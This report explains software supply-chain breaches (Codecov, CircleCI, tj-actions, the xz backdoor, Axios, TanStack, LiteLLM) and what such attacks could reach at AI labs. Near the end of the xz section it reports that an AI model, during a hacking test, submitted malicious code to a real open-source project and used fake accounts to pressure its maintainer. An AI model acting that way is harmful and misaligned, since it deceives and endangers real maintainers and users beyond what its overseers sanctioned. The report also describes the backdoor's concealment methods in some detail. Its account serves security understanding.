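A flaw in Kubernetes would not directly affect the training jobs that Google, Meta and DeepSeek run on their own schedulers. But fewer outsiders have examined those schedulers, and an intruder who controlled one could still run code across a cluster. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that it restricts what its researchers' containers may do and isolates some riskier jobs further. No lab has published enough for outsiders to judge how well such restrictions work.

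The copies of PyTorch most at risk are probably those that researchers install from PyPI for quick experiments. A malicious package on a researcher's laptop would be outside the environment that holds the model weights. But if the laptop has a login for the scheduler, the attacker could use that login to start a job on the cluster.

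## What did the breaches of Codecov, CircleCI and tj-actions show?

Build systems hold many more logins than a researcher's laptop does. Attackers targeted those logins through the testing tool Codecov in 2021, the build service CircleCI in 2022, and the free helper program tj-actions/changed-files in 2025.

### Why a build system holds secrets

A CI/CD run usually starts when a developer submits a change to a program. The CI/CD service starts a machine called a runner, which downloads the code and any outside packages, builds the program and tests it. If the change is ready for release, the runner may also sign the program, publish it and install it on the company's servers.

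The runner needs credentials for most of this: an access token to fetch private code, a signing key to prove who made the release, and a login for the production servers. Nobody is there to type a password, so developers store these secrets with the CI/CD service. GitHub keeps them encrypted until a build script needs them, according to Snyk, a security company.

The runner also runs outside code, so one compromised tool may be able to read every secret the runner is given. A company can reduce this risk by splitting the work into separate jobs and giving each one only the secrets it needs.

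### Codecov's upload script, January to April 2021

Codecov's product measures how much of a program's code its tests run. To send the results, customers' runners downloaded a small script from Codecov's website and ran it immediately. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that the company had accidentally left a storage key in software it offered to the public. An attacker found the key and used it to alter the script.

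The attacker added a single line that sent the runner's environment variables, which are settings that often include secrets, and the address of the customer's code to an outside server. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) counts 108 separate periods between January 31 and April 1 when the altered script was online, so some customers who used the script in those months would have got a clean copy.

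Nobody reported the change for 60 days. Then a customer found that the script's hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, didn't match the one Codecov had published on GitHub. The check worked because the attacker had changed the script but not the published hash, which was stored elsewhere. Codecov admitted that it had never properly documented how to do this check. It notified customers on April 15, two weeks after the discovery, according to CISA's *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency.

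Codecov said it had 29,000 customers, according to SC Media, but it did not publish how many had run the altered script. Investigators told Reuters that the hackers had entered hundreds of customers' networks (*Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites*, 2021). A month after the disclosure, only four companies had publicly admitted being affected, according to The Record's *Security firm Rapid7 says Codecov hackers accessed some of its source code*.

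About a week later, Mercari (2021), a Japanese online marketplace, reported some of the most serious confirmed damage. An intruder had accessed part of its source code, which contained 17,085 records of payments to users. The intruder also copied several code repositories from the communications company Twilio (2021), including one with a small number of customers' email addresses. GitHub noticed the copying and warned Twilio.

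The most worrying exposure may have been at HashiCorp (2021), which makes tools for managing cloud systems. The altered script ran in build jobs that held the private key HashiCorp used to sign its downloads. A thief with that key could have made a malicious file look like a genuine HashiCorp release, though they would still have needed a way to get it to customers. HashiCorp found no sign that anyone had used the key, but revoked it and signed its existing releases again. It also had to update Terraform, its program for setting up cloud machines, because Terraform used the key to check some downloads automatically.

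Some customers had limited the damage in advance. Rapid7 (2021), a security company, had used the script only on one server that built internal tools, and not on any that built its products. The intruder reached a few repositories for those tools, which contained some passwords and customer alert data, but did not reach production systems. The volunteers who maintain Python's main encryption packages used Codecov in many test jobs but lost nothing. Gaynor (2021) explained in *codecov security incident* that those jobs held no secrets and that the jobs that built releases did not use Codecov.

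Codecov could not determine who was responsible.

### CircleCI's customer secrets, December 2022 to January 2023

CircleCI runs whole CI/CD systems for its customers, so it stored their secrets itself. CircleCI (2023) traced its breach to malware that infected an engineer's laptop on December 16, 2022. The malware, which the company's antivirus software missed, stole a session cookie, the file that keeps a user logged in. The attacker could then pose as the engineer without passing two-factor login.

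The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's production systems, so the attacker could create them too. The attacker explored the systems on December 19 and copied customers' tokens, keys and environment variables on December 22. The stolen data was encrypted, but the attacker also took the encryption keys from the memory of a running program.

A customer noticed suspicious activity on its GitHub account and alerted CircleCI on December 29, a week after the theft. By January 4, CircleCI had worked out how the attacker got in, and that day it told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. It did not say how many customers' secrets the attacker had copied. When it published its report later that month, fewer than five customers had told it that someone had used their secrets to break into other systems.

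That figure counts only customers who noticed a break-in and reported it within a few weeks. CircleCI said there was "no way for us to know" whether the attacker had used a particular secret, because any break-in would have happened on another company's systems. HashiCorp (2023) replaced everything it had stored in or connected to CircleCI, including several signing keys, although it again found no unauthorised access.

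### tj-actions and its links to other projects, March 2025

A GitHub action is a ready-made step that developers can add to their CI/CD runs. One such action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a proposed change affects. More than 23,000 code repositories used it, according to *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025).

The attacker reached it through two other open-source projects. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed the route:

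- In November 2024, a maintainer of SpotBugs, which finds errors in Java programs, put a personal GitHub token into a build script. On December 6 the attacker proposed a change to the project that made the build system give up the token.
- The attacker waited three months before using it. On March 11, 2025 it got them into SpotBugs' main repository, where they stole another token from someone who also worked on reviewdog, a set of code-checking actions.
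- The second token let the attacker alter a reviewdog action for just under two hours. The build system for tj-actions ran the altered action and gave up a token that could change changed-files itself.

The attacker seems to have been targeting one company, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Gil and colleagues found strong evidence of this in a malicious version of changed-files that the attacker had written specifically for Coinbase's open-source project agentkit. The security company Wiz also concluded that Coinbase was the original target, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Agentkit had started using changed-files on March 7, and on March 14 its build system ran the malicious version and leaked a token that gave write access to the project's code. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and a maintainer removed the affected build script about an hour and a half after the leak. Coinbase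 said the attack had done no damage.

Twenty minutes after Coinbase removed the script, the attacker put malicious code into every version of changed-files. The code printed each project's secrets into its build log, which anyone could read if the project was public. Gil and colleagues could not explain why someone who had worked quietly for months would do something so easy to notice. The attacker may have stopped caring about stealth after losing access to Coinbase.

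StepSecurity, whose software monitors build systems, noticed the action connecting to an unexpected address that day. GitHub took changed-files offline about 21 hours after the attacker altered every version, and restored a clean copy eight hours later. But the attacker had held the first stolen token for 98 days by the time anyone raised the alarm.

Two security companies searched public repositories to see how many had leaked secrets. GitGuardian (2025) counted individual runs, while Endor Labs counted repositories (figures in Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*).

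| | GitGuardian | Endor Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to changed-files | About 14,000 repositories | 5,416 repositories |
| Ran during the attack | 1,104 runs | 614 repositories |
| Affected | 276 runs with signs of exploitation | 218 repositories that leaked secrets |

The two counts cover different samples, but both are far below 23,000. GitGuardian may have missed some leaks, because the owners of 256 runs had already deleted their logs. Of the 603 leaked secrets it found, 466 were temporary GitHub tokens. An attacker would have had to use such a token before the run ended, as a researcher at Endor Labs pointed out in SC Media UK's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens*. The rest included secrets more useful to an attacker, such as keys for Amazon's cloud. Only 1% of the leaked secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them.

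### Why a fixed hash would have stopped the tj-actions change

Most projects referred to changed-files by a version label such as v39. On GitHub, a label points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with the right permissions can point it to another. The attacker redirected all 361 labels to the malicious code, according to *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025). Even a project that had kept the same version for years would therefore have got the malicious code on its next run.

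A build script can instead name the code's full hash. GitHub then has to supply exactly that code, because any change an attacker made would also change the hash. Because they used a full hash, some projects ran the action during the attack without leaking anything. Only 30% of the references GitGuardian found used a fixed hash.

A fixed hash doesn't help if a developer updates at the wrong moment and adopts the malicious version's hash. It also covers only the code it identifies. The tj-actions build system ran an action that called reviewdog's action by the label v1. Fixing the outer action's hash would not have stopped it from running whatever code the attacker pointed v1 to.

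Codecov's customers had a similar problem, because their runners downloaded whatever script was on the website that day. Checking the script's hash before running it would have stopped the attack. A fixed hash would have made no difference at CircleCI, because the attacker stole secrets without altering any code that customers used.

### Why was confirmed harm so much narrower than exposure?

Confirmed harm was less widespread than exposure partly because some exposed organizations did escape harm. Many of the tj-actions secrets had expired, and some of Codecov's users had kept secrets out of their test jobs. An attacker with thousands of stolen passwords also has to choose which ones are worth using, as the attackers' interest in Coinbase suggests.

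But the confirmed cases are only a minimum. A stolen token looks like the customer's own login, so victims may never notice its use, or may notice and prefer to keep quiet. Investigators told Reuters that hundreds of networks at Codecov's customers had been breached, but only a handful of companies came forward.

This uncertainty is why so many customers had to replace secrets that the attackers may never have used. Even the tj-actions logs, which showed which secrets had leaked, did not show who had read them. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) told users to treat any secret they found in the logs as compromised and replace it immediately. Replacing secrets on this scale is slow. CircleCI took a week to replace its customers' GitHub tokens, even after GitHub agreed to raise the limits on how fast it could do so.

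Outsiders gave the first warning in all three cases, as the State Department did when Storm-0558 was reading the email of Microsoft's customers. So a supplier that has reported no breach may only lack customers who check hashes or watch for strange logins.

Attackers have kept using this method. GitHub describes a pattern over the past year of attackers stealing secrets from build systems, then using them to publish malicious packages and break into more projects. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Workflows Attack Affects Hundreds of Repos, Thousands of Secrets* reports that one campaign discovered in September 2025 involved thousands of secrets from hundreds of repositories.

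### What could such an attack reach at a lab?

No frontier lab has come forward as a victim in these three cases. The damage to a lab from a similar breach would depend on what its build system could log in to.

If a lab's build system has no credentials for stored checkpoints and no network connection to the machines that use them, an attacker who stole all the build system's secrets could not use them to copy the weights. The attacker could still read the lab's private code, publish software under its name and get into any other cloud accounts that the secrets opened. The intruders took source code from Mercari, Twilio and Rapid7, and a lab's source code would include its training methods.

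The attacker could also change what the lab builds. If the training programs and inference servers that run in the weight environment come from the build system, the lab itself could carry the attacker's code inside. That code could read the weights or sabotage a training run without a stolen login, though limits on outgoing traffic would still make the weights harder to steal.

Keeping the two apart is also difficult. Developers want to test training code on real accelerators, and a system that automatically installs software on the machines running Claude or GPT normally needs a login for them. A lab can avoid storing that login in the build system by having the protected machines fetch approved software themselves. But someone still has to decide what to approve, and the lab's signature on the software offers little protection if an attacker controlled the build system that added it.

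A lab that runs its own CI/CD system, as Google and Meta do, would have avoided the CircleCI breach, but not necessarily the other two. Codecov warned that even customers who ran its product on their own machines could have been affected if their build jobs still downloaded the script from Codecov's website.

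## How did the xz backdoor get into Linux?

The attacker who got into xz Utils, a set of free compression tools, did it by volunteering, rather than by stealing access as the attackers in the Codecov, CircleCI and tj-actions breaches did. Someone using the name Jia Tan did more than two years of mostly useful work on the project and earned the right to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan published one with a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that installed it.

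### Why a login service loaded a compression library

Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, designed the xz file format with others between 2005 and 2008. Files compressed with xz are about 70% of the size they would be with gzip, an older tool, and Linux developers use xz to compress software, including the kernel. Most of the compression happens in a library called liblzma, which other programs can also load.

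Administrators usually log in to remote Linux machines over SSH, an encrypted connection. The program that handles these logins, sshd, runs as root and has to accept connections from people who haven't logged in yet. The standard version of sshd, from the OpenSSH project, doesn't use liblzma. But Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions (packaged versions of Linux) had modified sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it was ready. To send that one message, sshd loaded systemd's library, which loaded liblzma because systemd can compress its logs.

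On those systems, a flaw or backdoor in a volunteer-maintained compression library could affect sshd, the program that controls who can log in remotely. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reports that Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not modified sshd this way, so their sshd never loaded liblzma.

### The takeover, 2021 to 2024

Jia Tan's first contribution to xz, on October 29, 2021, was a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and they still look harmless in hindsight. A change the same account made that year to libarchive, a library for reading archive files, looks worse. Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes Ars Technica's finding that the change replaced a function with a less secure one, and nobody noticed at the time.

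Collin was maintaining xz alone and unpaid. In April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long to be merged, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

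The emails then became harsher. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens told him to be aware of his limits and suggested he hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

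The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in stolen data. The complainers were probably fake, and whoever was behind Jia Tan may have controlled them. It's hard to know how much difference they made, since Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Tan before the worst emails arrived.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code to the project directly. In March 2023, Tan published a release for the first time and two days later arranged to receive the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source software. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, gaining control of it. Collin (2024) says in *XZ Utils backdoor* that only he had access to his own server and the code repositories there, but this did not prevent the attack because Tan could publish releases on GitHub.

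On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor's hidden code to the repository and the next day published the first release containing it, version 5.6.0. A second, 5.6.1, followed on March 9. Tan lobbied Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new versions, while someone using the name "Hans Jansen" lobbied Debian. Jansen had appeared once before, in June 2023, to contribute a performance feature that the backdoor later used.

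The attacker might soon have also had influence over the Linux kernel. On March 20 Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a second maintainer of the kernel's own xz code. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* finds no sign that Collin meant harm, and Tan may have asked him to make the proposal.

### How the attacker hid the code

The attacker put most of the backdoor in two files that the project used, or appeared to use, for testing, and the rest elsewhere. A compression tool has to be tested on damaged and unusual files, and nobody can tell by reading such a file whether its contents make sense. The developers had long stated in the project's notes that they had made many of the test files by hand, so there was no source code to compare them with. The two files did nothing without the rest of the backdoor.

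The trigger was only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that distributions download to build their packages. These archives often contain build scripts that aren't in the public repository, because the developers' tools generate them at release time. In the xz archive, one of these scripts had a small addition that extracted the hidden code from the test files and built it into liblzma. Someone reading the code on GitHub would not have seen this script, and a build from the repository would have produced a clean library.

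The script activated the backdoor only on Linux machines with x86-64 processors, the usual type from Intel and AMD, and only during a Debian or Red Hat-style package build. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suggests that the last condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The finished backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools.

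Once sshd had loaded the poisoned library, the backdoor took over a function sshd uses to check login keys. Ordinary logins still worked. But if a connection carried a command signed with the attacker's private key, sshd would run the command as root without asking for a login. Nobody without that key could use the backdoor, even if they found it. According to Schneier's post, no one has seen the attacker send a command, so the backdoor's intended use is unknown. The attacker could have used it to install malware or steal encryption keys, among many other things.

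Jia Tan had signed both poisoned archives as a legitimate maintainer, so checking the signatures would not have revealed anything wrong.

### The half-second delay

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was not a security researcher, noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new liblzma, up from 0.3 seconds. The backdoor caused the delay by searching sshd's memory for the functions it needed. Freund had also seen odd errors from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory bugs, and traced both problems to xz. At first he thought someone had compromised Debian's package.

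He warned Debian and other distributions privately on March 28 and published his findings on March 29, 34 days after the first poisoned release. He had found the backdoor because it was slow, and no routine security check had caught it.

Others had seen symptoms earlier, when Red Hat's distributions began to show Valgrind errors on March 4. Jia Tan published a false explanation and a fake fix, then quietly changed the backdoor to remove the real cause. People seem to have believed Tan, the maintainer they would normally ask.

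### Which distributions shipped it?

The poisoned versions mainly reached distributions for people who want the newest software or help to test it.

| Distribution | Shipped a poisoned version? | Could the backdoor work in sshd? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable and testing | Yes, from February 26 and March 5 | Yes |
| Fedora Rawhide and Fedora 40 beta | Yes | Unclear for the beta |
| Kali and openSUSE Tumbleweed | Yes | Probably |
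| Arch and Gentoo | Yes | No, their sshd did not load liblzma |
| Ubuntu 24.04, before release | Only in an area for proposed packages | Only if someone installed it from there |
| Debian stable, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Fedora 38 and 39, released Ubuntu versions | No | No |

Red Hat (2024) said that the Fedora 40 beta contained the compromised library but did not appear to be affected by the exploit. Red Hat later described the beta's nightly builds as affected, which may just mean that they contained the library.

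Ubuntu came closer to releasing the backdoor than the table might suggest. Records on Launchpad (2024), the site where Ubuntu's developers manage packages, show version 5.6.0 in the proposed area from February 26 to March 28. It was waiting to enter Ubuntu 24.04, which would be the basis for millions of servers. It never got into the daily test builds, according to Ubuntu's *Xz/liblzma security update (post #2)*. Ubuntu still deleted and rebuilt every program it had built for 24.04 since February 26, in case the library had affected them. This delayed the beta by a week, to April 11, according to Ubuntu's *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024). Debian stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines.

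### How long would it have taken to reach AI clusters?

Labs don't normally train models on test versions of Linux. They rarely say which version they use, but Ubuntu's long-term support releases, which come out every two years, are a reasonable guide. NVIDIA bases DGX OS, the operating system for its AI servers, on these releases. NVIDIA's *Release Guidance* says that the servers also get Ubuntu's packages from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu.

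| Event | Date | Days after the first poisoned release |
|---|---|---|
| First poisoned release | February 24, 2024 | 0 |
| Freund's disclosure | March 29, 2024 | 34 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 release | April 25, 2024 | 61 |
| First DGX OS release on Ubuntu 24.04 | January 29, 2025 | 340 |

If Freund had not noticed the backdoor, it could have been in a stable Ubuntu release less than four weeks later. Going by the dates in NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, it would have reached DGX OS after about 11 months. But NVIDIA is sometimes faster. It released DGX OS 8 on August 31, 2026, about four months after the Ubuntu version it is based on (NVIDIA, *Release Notes*, 2026). At that pace, the backdoor would have arrived in a little over six months.

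A lab could have installed Ubuntu 24.04 on rented GPU machines in April 2024 without waiting for DGX OS, though few companies move an expensive cluster to a new operating system within a month of its release. AWS's *Deep Learning Base OSS Nvidia Driver GPU AMI (Ubuntu 24.04) 20250926* (2025) shows that by September 2025, Amazon's standard system image for several kinds of GPU machine, including the P5 and P6-B200, used Ubuntu 24.04. Clusters that stayed on Ubuntu 22.04 would have been safe, because Ubuntu rarely adds new versions of packages to a finished release.

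The backdoor might not have stayed secret for that long. Many more people would have been running the backdoored version of xz from April, and any of them could have noticed the slow logins. The attacker might have fixed the delay before Ubuntu 24.04 was released, as they had fixed the Valgrind errors. Getting a new version of xz into Ubuntu 24.04 would have been harder after that.

A change to systemd was also about to cut the link between sshd and liblzma. A developer proposed it on February 29, apparently for unrelated reasons, and it was merged on March 5. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes a theory that the attacker had heard about the plan and was rushing to finish. The change first appeared in systemd 256, in June 2024, too late for Ubuntu 24.04, which uses version 255. Debian 13 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, both released in 2025, use later versions, so the backdoor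 probably wouldn't have worked on them without modification. Ubuntu 24.04 may have been the attacker's only chance to get the backdoor, as designed, into a major stable release.

Even on Ubuntu 24.04, many AI machines would have been out of the attacker's reach. The backdoor would have worked on NVIDIA's x86-64 servers, such as the DGX H100 and DGX B200, but not on its GB200 and GB300 systems, which use Arm processors. The attacker would also have needed a network connection to sshd, and labs have good reason to keep training machines off the open internet. But an attacker already inside a lab's network could have used one private key to get root access to every vulnerable machine they could connect to, including any that held unencrypted weights.

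### Was a state behind it?

A state was probably behind the xz backdoor, but no government or security company has publicly named one. The strongest evidence is that the attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, worked for more than two years without any visible income from it, while most criminals want to be paid sooner. The attacker also maintained several identities that left almost no other trace, and built a backdoor that only they could use. The Intercept (2024) called the attack "a sophisticated, meticulous operation". An intelligence agency would have the time for such a project and a use for secret access to servers around the world.

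None of this required a state's resources, however. Jia Tan's visible work looks like a part-time job for one good programmer, perhaps with a colleague or two. Even a routine state operation in RAND's OC4 class takes far more effort. A company that sells governments access to hacked systems could have done it, and so could an unusually patient criminal group.

The quality of the work was also uneven. One programmer who examined the build scripts found very basic mistakes, including a comparison that failed because of missing spaces. This may mean several people with different skills worked on the backdoor. The mistakes aren't good evidence against state involvement, since intelligence agencies also employ careless programmers.

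Most of the time zones on Jia Tan's code changes matched China's, but a few matched Eastern Europe's, so some people suspected that the attacker was really in Eastern Europe and had slipped up. Colomar (2024), a programmer who had raised this possibility, looked more closely and withdrew it as "a red herring". In the changes he checked, the odd time zone seemed to come from Collin's work, which Tan had only added to the repository. Collin's own review of the changes, published by his project, Tukaani, also lists ordinary explanations for such mismatches. The remaining time zone, China's, is very weak evidence of where Jia Tan was, because anyone can set it on a computer.

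Investigators often identify a state by looking at whom it attacked. They can't do that here, because nobody has found a victim.

### What has changed since?

Collin reviewed the project's code changes and published clean releases on May 29, 2024. He has accepted donations since January 2025, except from people in Finland, because of the country's fundraising law. He is writing an article about what others can learn from the attack, but the work has taken much longer than he expected.

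Other open-source projects became more suspicious of eager volunteers. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned that it had received similar emails from strangers who wanted to become maintainers of a popular project. There is also some new funding for maintainers, such as a fellowship from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. Such programmes reach few people, though, and a typical AI system uses thousands of outside packages.

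Several projects have changed how they obtain or check source code. On March 28, 2024, Arch began building xz from the xz project's public repository instead of the release archive, which would have kept out the trigger. *New supply-chain security tool*, posted to a mailing list that April, announced backseat-signed, a program that checks where a distribution's source archives come from. A malicious maintainer could still put the trigger in the repository, but more people would have a chance to see it there.

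Distributions could not have stopped the backdoor simply by regenerating the project's build scripts instead of trusting the ones in the archive. One developer found that the standard tool would have kept the malicious script because it had a higher version number than the clean one. Reproducible builds, which let outsiders confirm that a program matches its source, would not have helped either, because everyone would have started from the same compromised archive.

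OpenSSH now has its own way to notify systemd, so distributions no longer need to load systemd's library into sshd to do it. Removing a dependency like this is probably more reliable than inspecting every library it brings in, but someone has to notice the dependency first.

In August 2025 the security company Binarly found the backdoor still present in several Debian container images on Docker Hub, a public registry, according to Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor*. Debian declined to remove the images and described them as historical artifacts. The risk is small because containers seldom run sshd, but a lab that built on one of these images would bring the backdoored library into its own systems.

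In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 tried a faster and cruder version of the same approach during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hacking test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours and that the maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

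## Has one compromise already reached several AI labs?

Yes, but no attacker is publicly known to have reached the model weights. In May 2026, one hacking campaign hit both OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company. Another campaign that spring led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A mistake in one testing company's set-up also affected four labs, though nobody had broken into that company.

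| Case (all 2026) | What went wrong | Labs touched | Outcome for the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, a JavaScript library (March) | Malicious releases | OpenAI | Foothold in a build system |
| LiteLLM, a tool for calling AI models (March) | Malicious releases | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, through Mercor | Possible theft of training data from Mercor, not from the labs' own systems |
| TanStack, a set of web-development libraries (May) | Malicious releases | OpenAI, and Mistral in the same campaign | Foothold on two OpenAI devices and theft of some credentials; malicious versions of Mistral's packages |
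| Irregular, a testing company (from April) | A mistake, not a compromise | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | None of the four; the labs' models broke into other organisations |
| LiteLLM again (October) | Malicious release | None known | None known |

### A malicious release in OpenAI's signing system

Axios is a library (unrelated to the news site) that JavaScript programs use to request data over the web. It is downloaded over 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek. In late March 2026, attackers took over a lead maintainer's account on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and published two malicious versions of Axios. Each version brought in an extra package that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean hacking group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

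The malicious versions were available for only a few hours, but on March 31 one of OpenAI's automated build jobs downloaded and ran one of them. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job signed the company's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It therefore had access to the certificate that proves the apps come from OpenAI.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until May 8 to update their apps. A thief could have signed malware with the old certificate. But Macs by default also require Apple's approval for software signed this way, and OpenAI had arranged for Apple to stop approving anything new signed with that certificate.

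The company named two configuration errors. The job referred to a GitHub action by a movable version label instead of a full hash, the same weakness that the tj-actions attacker had exploited a year earlier. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted a newly released version of Axios. Even a one-day waiting period would have blocked that version. Pinning the action to a full hash might not have helped if the action still fetched the newest Axios.

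This was a foothold in a fairly sensitive build system. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had altered its software or accessed user data or intellectual property, and no public evidence connects the signing job to the machines that hold GPT's weights.

### TanStack's packages had valid provenance

On May 11, three days after OpenAI's deadline for replacing the old certificate, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack's libraries on npm as part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. The malicious versions had valid provenance, which is signed evidence of where and how software was built.

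The attackers had got their code to run inside TanStack's real release process, rather than forging the provenance. A release job like this has a temporary identity that npm accepts, and malicious code running in the job can use that identity as the release script does. The provenance therefore correctly recorded that the packages came from TanStack's build system, but, like SolarWinds' signature, it could not show that the build system was uncompromised at the time.

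The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). It then got into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could use and stole what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on iPhones, Macs, Windows and Android, so the company had to replace its certificates for the second time in two months. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the credentials or gone on to other systems, and said that no other code or information had been affected.

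After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun to roll out software to check the provenance of packages and a minimum age for new ones. The two devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The minimum age would presumably have blocked it, since a provenance check could have accepted TanStack's packages.

The same campaign put malicious code into software packages that Mistral publishes. The attackers needed some way to publish under Mistral's name, so they got further into Mistral than they would have into a company that only installed a bad package. The direct danger was to developers who installed Mistral's packages, and the malicious code in them is not evidence that anyone reached the machines that train Mistral's models.

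OpenAI and Mistral are the clearest public example of one campaign compromising something at two AI developers. The attackers do not seem to have set out to hit both, or to have needed to, because malware that spreads through popular packages reaches whoever installs them.

### LiteLLM was compromised twice

A machine that runs LiteLLM often holds keys to several companies' AI services, which makes it attractive to thieves. LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

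The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, began with Trivy, a free security scanner that many projects run in their build systems. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that one of Trivy's build scripts ran code proposed by outsiders and gave that code access to the project's secrets. Researchers had found a similar weakness in PyTorch's build machines in 2023. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the compromise of Trivy to March 19 and traces several more attacks over the following eight days to the same campaign.

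LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the compromised scanner, which led to the theft of a token for publishing on PyPI, according to PyPI's incident report. On March 24 the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not have to change LiteLLM's public source code, so reading the code on GitHub would not have revealed the attack.

PyPI blocked the two compromised LiteLLM versions after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and Kubernetes access tokens. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because the image pinned its components to specific versions.

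Months later the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. CloudSEK cautioned that the figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent checking, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The organisations that may have been affected include NVIDIA and AWS, two of the labs' largest suppliers.

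The October attack started with a mistake in May. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that on May 27 someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company soon noticed and removed the file. It also decided to cancel the exposed keys, but never cancelled the master key.

On October 10, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given them one belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation. The attacker took this token and used it to steal two engineers' tokens from the build system.

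The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. They could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. A release normally also needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the office requirement anyway, though this might have attracted attention.

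The malicious version was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM took almost another hour to remove the Docker images, because it had to wake the people with access to them. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims may be lower, since one build system may download the same version many times.

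Within about four and a half hours of the release, someone was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they could use. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense. Wang also found that inside LiteLLM's own systems the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI services. These keys let a thief send questions to Claude or GPT, but not copy the models. Martin reports that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26, and no frontier lab is publicly known to have run any of the three malicious versions.

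### What did the Mercor thieves take?

The March attack reached the labs through Mercor, a startup that uses LiteLLM. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce data that improves AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor has confirmed a breach and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

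The loss of contractors' personal information is better documented. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) mentions biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, along with at least seven class-action lawsuits. The screenshots could also matter to the labs if they were taken while contractors worked on a lab's tasks.

It is much less clear what the thieves took from the labs' projects. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* refers to unconfirmed reports that the thieves compromised customers' datasets and details of secret projects. Mercor had not confirmed how much data it lost, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

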